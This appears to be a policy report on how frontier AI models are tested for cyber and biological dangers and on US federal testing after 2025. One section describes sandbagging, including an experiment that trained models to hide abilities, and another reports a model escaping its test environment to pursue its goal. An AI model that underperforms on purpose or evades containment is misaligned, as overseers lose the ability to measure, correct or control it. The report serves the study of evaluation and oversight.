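Cyber tests have an advantage over biology tests because a computer can check the results. In Cybench, a model either finds the hidden string or does not, so nobody has to judge whether its plan would have worked. A program that breaks into a practice system is also much like one that breaks into a real system with the same flaw, whereas a biology protocol is only text until someone carries it out.

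In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 solved fewer than half of Cybench's challenges. In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested 18 models on similar challenges and on a harder task, analyzing a flaw and then building a working attack. The laboratory reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* that none of the models crossed its early-warning line for cyberattacks.

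That finding is now out of date. Models have since solved most of Cybench, and developers have turned to harder tests. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was far better than Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks such as exploit development. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for a model released that November, gives scores for two newer tests, CyScenarioBench and CVE Rediscovery. CVE numbers identify publicly known software flaws, so the second test presumably measures whether models can rediscover them.

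| Model | CyScenarioBench | CVE Rediscovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 61.7% | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, without safeguards | 67.6% | 81.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 76.3% | 89.6% |

The best score on CVE Rediscovery is near 90 percent, so the top scores may soon be as close together as they are on WMDP. CyScenarioBench leaves more room for scores to rise, but each company's scores come from different tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61 percent, which can't be compared with Mythos 5.2's 76.3 percent.

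Test results also depend on which version of a model the testers use. Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that intervene during cyber tasks. Anthropic therefore lists Mythos's scores for these tests. Those scores are a better guide to what a thief could do with the weights, while Fable's would better reflect what an ordinary customer could do.

### Uplift on paper

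Uplift trials include human participants, whom quiz questions leave out. The research institute RAND and OpenAI published studies of this kind in early 2024, but they tested planning and looking up information rather than laboratory work. Few companies followed. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of seven leading AI developers, Anthropic.

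Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Participants with Claude did noticeably better. This was one reason Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed stricter safeguards, and it released the model with them. A trial this small can support a precaution, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much Claude helped.

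The data company Scale AI and SecureBio ran a broader study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). It gave 57 beginners problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. For each problem, a participant had either several leading models or only the internet. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent with only the internet to just over 17 percent with the models, a little more than threefold. The study's main result, that models made beginners 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds.

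On VCT, beginners scored 5.1 percent with the internet and 27.7 percent with models, above the experts' 22.2 percent. On a molecular biology test, beginners with models scored 25.3 percent, still below the experts' 32.5 percent. Models made no clear difference on one long virology task, possibly because everyone had already received the key scientific paper.

Models alone often did better than people using them. The best model scored 60.5 percent on LAB-Bench, whereas people using models scored 42.2 percent. A quiz score can therefore overstate how much a model helps a beginner, who has to ask good questions and recognize a good answer, although an attacker could simply copy the model's answer.

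Only ten of the 57 participants took the written tests, including VCT, although each answered many questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 did coding tasks, usually one each, either with or without models. Everyone knew whether they had a model, which may have affected their effort. Beating virologists on a written test also doesn't show that a beginner can do the lab work.

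### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Earlier hands-on studies had been short or had no more than about ten participants. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a much larger one, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The group recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

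The core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble two rings of DNA and produce a virus that makes cells glow green. Together they modeled how someone would build a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants got a goal but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

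Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed all three tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the trial was largely inconclusive.

They therefore decided, after seeing the data, to combine the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. Its best estimate was that access to an AI model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Access could have modestly hindered people or substantially helped them, but it probably did not make success five times as likely.

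Other results lean toward some help:

- In growing cells, 68.8 percent of those with models succeeded, against 55.3 percent of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner.
- More people in the model group got through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
- The group with models started more tasks, although it did not finish significantly more of them.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. That fits the usual explanation for the disappointing result, that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and doing. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without them increasingly thought a model would have been useful.

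Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, argue that poor advice was also to blame. With others at SecureBio and RAND, they reexamined the participants' notebooks and chats from the DNA task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as having asked for the right pieces of DNA, but many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded. Counting only the people who had a chance of succeeding therefore raises the success rate at the bench from 21 percent to 41 percent.

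Choosing the DNA needs no manual skill, so a better model could have helped. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial to find more uplift, which seems likely. But the 41 percent figure may overstate everyone else's chances of success, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab.

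In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so an attacker's inexperience offers little protection. The trial's results give this some support, since more than half of the people without models learned to grow cells, which the trial's designers had expected to be harder. But the trial left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks into one project, all of which a real attacker would have to do. An attacker might, however, have more than the eight weeks the trial allowed.

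### Can trials keep up with the models?

OpenAI released GPT-5 in the middle of the Active Site trial, and the results appeared six months after the last session. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* concludes that rigorous long trials don't fit companies' release schedules. It proposes running one about every six months to check whether cheaper benchmarks are still a good guide. It identifies the main obstacle as a shortage of people who can run such trials well, rather than money.

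Companies run shorter trials, increasingly with trained scientists. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the work. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten using Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the six people with only the internet. Nobody produced a complete procedure. Anthropic had set its threshold for concern at an average below 1.8 critical failures.

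An earlier group of ten had averaged 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5, an older model than Opus 4.6, but that group had four days instead of three to use its 16 hours. The extra day or chance could explain why the newer model appeared to help less, and with groups of ten there is no good way to tell.

Expert opinion is quicker to collect but varies more. When Anthropic asked chemistry specialists to rate the uplift from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, two gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it a 0. In another exercise, teams used the same model to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell plans by general biologists from plans by teams with plant specialists, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. But the exercise didn't measure uplift, because every team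 used the model.

Anthropic has to combine all this evidence into a judgment, and it did not base either of the following conclusions on a single score. In June 2026 it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It later concluded that Mythos 5.1 still could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons, but it restricted access to some of the model's biology skills anyway.

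### Models that notice tests or hold back

Testers who measure what a model can do generally assume that it is performing as well as it can. Some models can tell when they are being evaluated, and a multiple-choice question about viruses looks unlike an ordinary conversation. Noticing a test is a problem only if the model behaves differently as a result, because testers then learn little about how it would behave in use.

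Refusal is a common form of this problem. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 scored too low on several biology tests and trials because it declined to help, so the company took many of its results from an earlier version without the usual safeguards. Even that version occasionally refused or did less than it could. Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions.

Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, would be worse. A model might hide an ability so that it isn't restricted or retrained. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to do badly on WMDP and VCT while keeping their unrelated skills, which showed that sandbagging is possible. They could detect these models by monitoring their reasoning, and further training on ordinary examples quickly restored the abilities. The researchers built these models to hold back, so the experiment doesn't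 show that released models sandbag.

Because of both problems, a low score is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. A model can't break into a practice computer by accident, but it can fail to for many reasons. Uplift trials are harder for a model to recognize as tests, because participants ask real questions over many days, but they can still be affected. If a model gave bad advice on purpose, the transcript might look just like an honest mistake. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the wrong advice in the Active Site trial to the limits of 2025 models, and the improvement they found in newer models fits that explanation.

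### How much did the order cause?

WMDP has the clearest link to the order because its developers cited the order, though they may have started work before Biden signed it. The later tests have a weaker link. The US AI Safety Institute used LAB-Bench and Cybench in its work under the order but had not commissioned either. FutureHouse, a research organization, designed LAB-Bench to measure abilities useful for biology research.

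The order appears to have influenced the uplift trials even less. The AI industry's Frontier Model Forum helped fund the Active Site trial. Hong and colleagues explain the need for it partly by pointing to the concerns of AI companies and governments, but the White House document they cite is from 2025, not 2023. Zhang and colleagues do cite NTIA's report on open models, which the order had required, but as one of 13 sources for the same concern. Citations are the best public evidence of influence, and they don't suggest that the trials depended on the order, though it may have encouraged funders and researchers who never mentioned it.

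Company policies explain more of the testing. After an international summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025). xAI's framework names WMDP, VCT and BioLP-bench, another biology test. Anthropic ran LAB-Bench and its first acquisition trial to decide which safeguards its policy required. These policies gave developers a reason to keep testing whatever the federal government did, but they are often vague. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve frameworks a median score of 18 percent against standards from industries such as aviation, and found that many thresholds rely on words like "severe" that nobody can measure.

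*BioTIER* (2026) reports that most leading AI companies now run private biosecurity tests, and that the European Union's AI Act is pushing them to formalize this work. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their frameworks. The UK institute's influence is most visible in its free testing program, Inspect, which both Zhang and colleagues in the United States and the Shanghai laboratory in China used to run their tests.

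The order's more lasting but less visible contribution may be to how testers use benchmarks. It told NIST to start creating guidance as well as benchmarks, and in 2026, after the order was revoked, NIST issued guidance on benchmark practice and on the statistics of evaluation. Testers need such guidance when five questions separate the top three models, or when changing the software reverses the ranking of two others.

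## What happened to federal testing after the order was revoked?

Federal agencies kept testing AI models after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but companies no longer had to report to them. Officials also concentrated more on hacking and published less. In June 2026 Trump signed a new order that set up a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and invited companies to let the government examine powerful models before release. The new order has no clause on biological or chemical weapons.

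### What ended and what survived

Biden appears never to have amended Order 14110. The short history in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists no changes between the order's signing in October 2023 and its revocation on 20 January 2025. Trump revoked it, along with other Biden orders, through Executive Order 14148.

Three days after revoking the order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It required officials to review the policies, directives and regulations that agencies had produced under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy of strengthening American leadership in AI. It also called for an action plan within 180 days. Neither of Trump's orders prohibited testing, so an agency could keep evaluating models if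 it had the money and its work passed the review.

Revoking the order also could not undo a finished report or cancel an agreement that a company had signed voluntarily. The table shows what happened to the main testing work.

| Work under the 2023 order | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Company reports to the Commerce Department | Ended before Commerce finished its permanent rule |
| NIST's guidelines on misuse | Still a draft, five days old, when the order ended |
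| NIST's work on benchmarks | Continued without the order; NIST issued guidance on benchmark practice in 2026 |
| Pre-release tests by the AI Safety Institute | Survived, because they depended on agreements with companies |
| TRAINS, the taskforce on national security testing | Survived; it came from a separate memorandum |
| Nuclear tests by the Energy Department | Continued, including the work with Anthropic on a classifier |
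| National Academies study of biological tools | Finished in 2025 |
| Agencies' review of their own hazardous data | Lapsed two days before its deadline |
| Reports by Homeland Security and NTIA | Already complete |

The biggest loss was the reporting requirement, the only duty the order imposed on companies. After January 2025, officials generally learned about a new model when its developer chose to tell them.

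### From safety institute to standards center

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center continued to work on cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The following month, the AI Action Plan gave CAISI the lead in evaluating advanced models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers.

Unlike Biden's order, the plan also told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quoted this instruction in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The task widened CAISI's work but added no testing for dangerous capabilities in the sense of skills that help someone make a weapon.

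The testing clauses of the 2023 order dealt mainly with weapons and hacking, which officials of both parties have treated as security matters. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift under Trump from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. That description fits the two administrations' general language better than their testing.

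CAISI had little money for this work. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. It also kept losing directors. In April 2026 Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, lost the job after four days. Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head while keeping his other job.

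CAISI still gained access to more models. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in 2024, so by then five leading developers had at some point agreed to federal testing. Axios called the May agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

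The new agreements were a change of attitude more than of method. Like the 2024 agreements, they depended on the companies' consent. The Congressional Research Service noted two weaknesses in the 2024 agreements: they did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and they did not include every leading company. The new agreements included more of the leading companies but still did not provide for public transparency.

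NIST also kept building tests. In July 2026 it announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that provides exclusive data for grading models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Exclusive data should help with one of the problems that affected WMDP, since a model is less likely to have been trained on the questions.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

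CAISI could test Chinese models without permission when their developers released the weights or sold access. It published research on significant security weaknesses in open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, praised this work in a letter reproduced in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), arguing that it helped American researchers, developers and businesses avoid unsafe products.

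The most detailed recent test was of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested its hacking abilities and wrote up their findings before then in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). That left time to warn people before anyone could download the model, but the institutes had no power to delay Moonshot's release.

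In one test, Kimi K3 had to break through a simulated company network by completing a chain of 32 steps across four sections. TechInformed reported that the testers had deliberately made the network vulnerable and given the model an initial foothold. The model completed the whole chain in one of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate well, and the true rate could be below 1 percent or above 40 percent.

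The network also had no active defenders who might have noticed and stopped the intrusion. According to The Decoder, the British institute concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it access. Many small businesses and local offices presumably have systems like that.

Kimi K3 was much weaker at building attacks on individual software flaws. Neither it nor GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, achieved a full exploit, while the leading American models did so in 20 of 41 tasks. CAISI also charted the cyber abilities of both countries' models since early 2025, using a rating scale modeled on the one for chess players. Both countries' models were improving, and the Chinese models were catching up but still behind.

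Kimi K3's safeguards were a more immediate worry. Khanna quoted the institutes' finding that they did not stop the model from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations during the tests. Anyone who downloads the model can also run it without the monitoring that a company can apply to a closed model. Khanna also cited an August report from a researcher who said the model had escaped a testing environment, reached the open internet and pursued its goal "by any means necessary".

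### How Mythos led to a new order

The push for a new federal order was largely a response to an American AI model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which it said could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, through a program called Project Glasswing, and federal agencies rushed to get access too. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by a Washington research center, traces the order to this announcement.

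According to CyberScoop (2026), an earlier draft of Executive Order 14409 would have given the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models for cybersecurity and national security concerns. Trump postponed the signing hours before it was due. The version he signed on 2 June shortened the period to "up to 30 days".

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, described the order and a related national security memorandum as a more cautious stance after a period of relative freedom for companies. CSIS concluded that supporters of faster AI development still dominated the administration. The text supports both readings. The administration now accepted, as it had not in 2025, that officials should examine some models before release, but it left companies free to refuse.

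### What Executive Order 14409 requires

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to do two things.

First, the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, had to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They had to consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, among other bodies, but Commerce was not one of the lead agencies.

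Second, they had to design a voluntary framework for companies. Suppose a company is finishing a model that is good at finding software flaws and plans to give it to some banks and power companies on 1 October. Under the order, it could:

1. ask the government whether the model meets the classified threshold
2. if it does, give officials access from as early as 1 September
3. work with officials to choose the trusted partners that get the model first, so that they can strengthen their defenses before others can use it to attack them

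The 30-day period ends when the company releases the model to trusted partners, who may have it for some time before the public does. Officials could therefore have more than 30 days before the general release, depending on the company's plans. They could also have less, because 30 days is a maximum.

A month may be too short for a thorough test, as the British institute's experience with o1 in 2024 suggests. Testers who already have a working benchmark could go faster, but a new model may still need new software or more attempts before it shows what it can do.

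Section 3(c) prohibits using the section to require any license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. A company can skip the framework without violating the order, or take part and still release its model even if the test results are alarming.

The order is unclear about the NSA director's role. It describes the benchmark, the threshold and the sharing of assessments with developers, then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, in consultation with other officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes this to mean that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Budd understood it to mean that the director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The first reading fits the wording better, because the order's preceding sentence is mainly about determining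 the threshold.

Officials also had to set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws, check them and coordinate repairs, with voluntary help from industry. Under the order, CISA had to make security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, available to bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These parts of the order treat hacking ability as something to use as well as to guard against, much as the 2023 order did in its pilots on finding flaws in government software.

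A lack of funding may limit these efforts. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order relies on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

### The two orders compared

| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyber capabilities |
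| Threshold | Public: 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models, until Commerce set permanent conditions | Classified, based on measured cyber capabilities |
| Duty on companies | Report training plans, security and red-teaming results | None; companies may offer access for up to 30 days |
| Testing body | Companies tested their own models; NIST wrote guidance and the Energy Department built tools | The NSA, the Treasury and CISA develop the benchmark, consulting NIST and others |
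| Publicity | NIST's guidance was public; companies' reports were confidential | Classified benchmark, unpublished framework |
| Open-weight models | Covered if above the threshold; Commerce studied their risks | No specific clause; the framework does not restrict them after release |

The 2026 threshold measures hacking ability directly, so it could catch a small distilled model that the compute threshold would have missed.

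But a company could work out in advance whether it would cross the compute threshold, and it cannot do that with a classified threshold. It has to ask the government, so it has to volunteer before it knows whether its model is covered. Officials also cannot apply a capability threshold to a model they have not tested. They could use a compute threshold to decide which companies to approach first, much as Heim and Koessler proposed.

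### The ban on foreign use of Claude Fable 5

About a week after Trump signed the voluntary order, his administration banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released as the publicly accessible version of its more powerful Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled the model. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban chaotic and thought it might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

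The ban worked like an export control, a legal limit on sending sensitive goods or technology abroad. American export law can treat giving a foreign person access to controlled technology as an export, even if that person is in the United States. Chatbot companies usually don't know their customers' nationalities, which may explain why Anthropic turned the model off instead of blocking some users.

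Order 14409 did not authorize the ban, since section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory licensing, so officials must have relied on some other power. The Congressional Research Service described the ban as a requirement that Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggested that Congress consider how it might affect companies' compliance. Companies might submit models early to avoid a sudden ban, or they might fear that showing officials a powerful model would provoke one.

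Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar told Sy (2026) on PBS NewsHour that the hands-off approach of a few months earlier was "sort of gone". By November, Anthropic was offering newer versions, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2.

### The framework that only participants may read

The White House met the deadline for the voluntary framework but did not publish it. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported for Reuters on 3 August that, according to a White House official, the details of the tests were finished. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The official did not immediately explain how the government would measure hacking ability or report the results. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House also would not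 reveal who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

Officials went over the framework with companies the next day. The White House had no plans to release it, according to three people familiar with the discussions cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The participants included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to an article republished by the AI Now Institute. Companies that were not invited did not know what the framework contained. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quotes a critical reaction in its headline.

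The order classified the benchmarking process but did not require the framework to be secret. Axios noted only that nothing in the order requires the framework to be published. Officials could publish the framework's rules for submitting a model and its protections for a company's secrets without revealing any test tasks.

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that the framework states it does not restrict open models once their developers have released them. Companies can submit closed models for review, but the framework leaves out open ones. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy argued that a cooperation scheme was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, because the government has no cooperative relationship with their makers.

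That is a good explanation for leaving out Chinese developers, but not for leaving out American ones. Nobody can withdraw an open model after its release, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more afraid of a few companies controlling closed AI than of Chinese competition. Officials have considered other measures against Chinese models, including a trade blacklist and an advisory discouraging their use, but these would not subject American open models to testing before release.

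The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked leading companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November, his administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

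### Did CAISI stop publishing its tests?

On 9 June 2026, a week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI (Ramkumar, cited in Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). According to Gizmodo's summary, the directive came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. On 30 June, Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, and asked that CAISI be allowed to resume publishing as far as possible.

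CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on NIST's website in July, after the reported instruction, so the halt was not complete. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models, or for work that the British institute could have published anyway.

CAISI reportedly published less than before, even on Chinese models. Khanna complained in August that its latest evaluations no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the Action Plan had called for such research. The plan's phrase "as appropriate" gave officials some discretion over publication. Khanna also cited reports that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies, and asked Lutnick to justify the removal by 1 September. In November the Associated Press still said that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

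By then CAISI had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered agencies in late September to call AI "super intelligence" and had given his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep the country ahead in AI, as ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) reported. The four-member force, led by Jay Clayton, is to coordinate federal work on AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026).

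Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but a center with no permanent head, a small budget and few publications would find it hard to resist pressure, and outsiders would have trouble noticing if it gave in.

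### Where biological and chemical testing now sits

No executive order now requires federal agencies to test AI models for biological or chemical dangers. Order 14409 includes nothing like the duties that Order 14110 gave the Energy Department in 2023. A model that could guide someone through making a nerve agent but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold for a covered frontier model, so its developer would have no reason to submit it under the new framework.

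The testing that remains is spread across several bodies:

- CAISSI can test models for these dangers under its agreements with companies, and was to oversee tests in classified settings under those of May 2026.
- The Energy Department still lists adversarial testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats among its work.
- The TRAINS taskforce can bring together specialists from the national laboratories, the military and the National Institutes of Health.
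- Companies run their own tests under their safety policies, and state and European laws require some of them to document this work.

The people doing this testing have expertise, but companies take part voluntarily. If a company ends its agreement, no federal rule requires it to accept a test elsewhere. Political decisions can also interrupt the work. In February 2026, for example, Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, although the Energy Department had worked with the company on nuclear risks for nearly two years.

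The focus on hacking was reasonable because the danger was easy to demonstrate. By 2026, models could break into practice systems and, in a few cases, real ones. The evidence on biology was less clear, since the largest laboratory trial found that models gave beginners little or no benefit. But that trial used models from 2025, and a biological attack could do harm that no software fix would reverse. The agencies best able to judge whether newer models pose a greater biological risk now publish very little.

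National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 of 5 June 2026 is mainly about speeding up the use of AI for national security and protecting data centers and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. It also directs defense, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on security, which could include joint testing, but it does not fill the gap in federal testing.

### Arguments about secrecy

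Keeping test questions secret prevents developers from training their models on them. A public hacking benchmark could also show foreign intelligence services which abilities American officials consider serious. A company is also more likely to let officials examine an unreleased model if it trusts them to keep its secrets.

Budd, who wanted CAISI to publish more, accepted part of this argument. He considered the NSA's expertise critical and warned that foreign governments might steal American technology or corrupt it. But he argued that public findings help other researchers and benchmark developers. He thought the NSA and CAISI could work side by side, which would let the NSA keep its hacking tests classified while CAISI published what it safely could.

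The Federation of American Scientists objected more specifically in October that if the NSA both writes the standard and applies it, nobody with the right expertise outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposed that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as additional assessors. These centers have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI companies. Government agencies would still make the final decision. However, the centers depend on contracts from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they might be slow to accuse the agency of a political error even though they could catch technical ones.

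The federation also wanted NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. This is a reasonable request, because a partner gets early access to a model that can find flaws in its competitors' software as well as its own. If NIST didn't explain how it chose partners, the choice could look like favoritism. In August it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify.

The Next Web argued that the classified benchmark, undisclosed threshold and preview period together create a gate that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. "Gate" is too strong for the order itself, since a company can release its model without asking. The word fits better after the Fable 5 ban, when companies had seen that the government might act against a model it disliked.

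The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety testing, in which government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and use it to set national standards. The comparison has limits, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network might help an attacker in a way that crash data does not. Officials could still leave out the method and publish other details, such as which models they tested and whether each one crossed the threshold.

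### Arguments about voluntary access

A voluntary scheme is quick to set up and needs no new law. The Congressional Research Service thought it might detect weaknesses or potential abuse earlier, and that companies might gain closer cooperation with defense and civilian agencies. Because companies don't have to hand over anything, it avoids the legal dispute over the Defense Production Act that surrounded the 2023 reporting duty. A cooperative company may also give testers more help than one just obeying an order.

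The Congressional Research Service also listed possible problems. Major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, and the review might be too short. Participants might face probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-teaming results. The government would also collect sensitive details about models and cyber threats in one place, which would attract hackers. The same concern had come up in 2024 about Commerce's planned file of company reports.

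Leading American companies have mostly agreed to testing, and OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. But these companies had reasons to cooperate that might not last, such as hoping for government contracts and fearing stricter rules. A company in financial trouble, or one racing to release ahead of a rival, could refuse testing to avoid a month's delay. The 2023 order required such companies to tell officials what they were building, although even then officials had no power to stop them.

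### Bills before Congress

Only Congress can make testing compulsory on a secure legal basis, and it has not done so. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service pointed to two proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment. A discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would set out transparency and assessment frameworks and security testing for frontier models. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft from early June, apparently the same one, that would also temporarily override certain state AI laws.

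Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three later proposals that go further: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

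All three proposals would give officials the power to stop a release, which neither executive order included. Requiring approval before release, as Schiff's bill does, is close to the licensing that Order 14409 disclaims and that Narayanan and colleagues opposed in 2023. It would also need a pass mark, and testers still disagree about which results show that a model is too dangerous to release. Evaluators inside a company would avoid some of the problems of short tests, because they could follow a model through its training instead of getting access a month before release.

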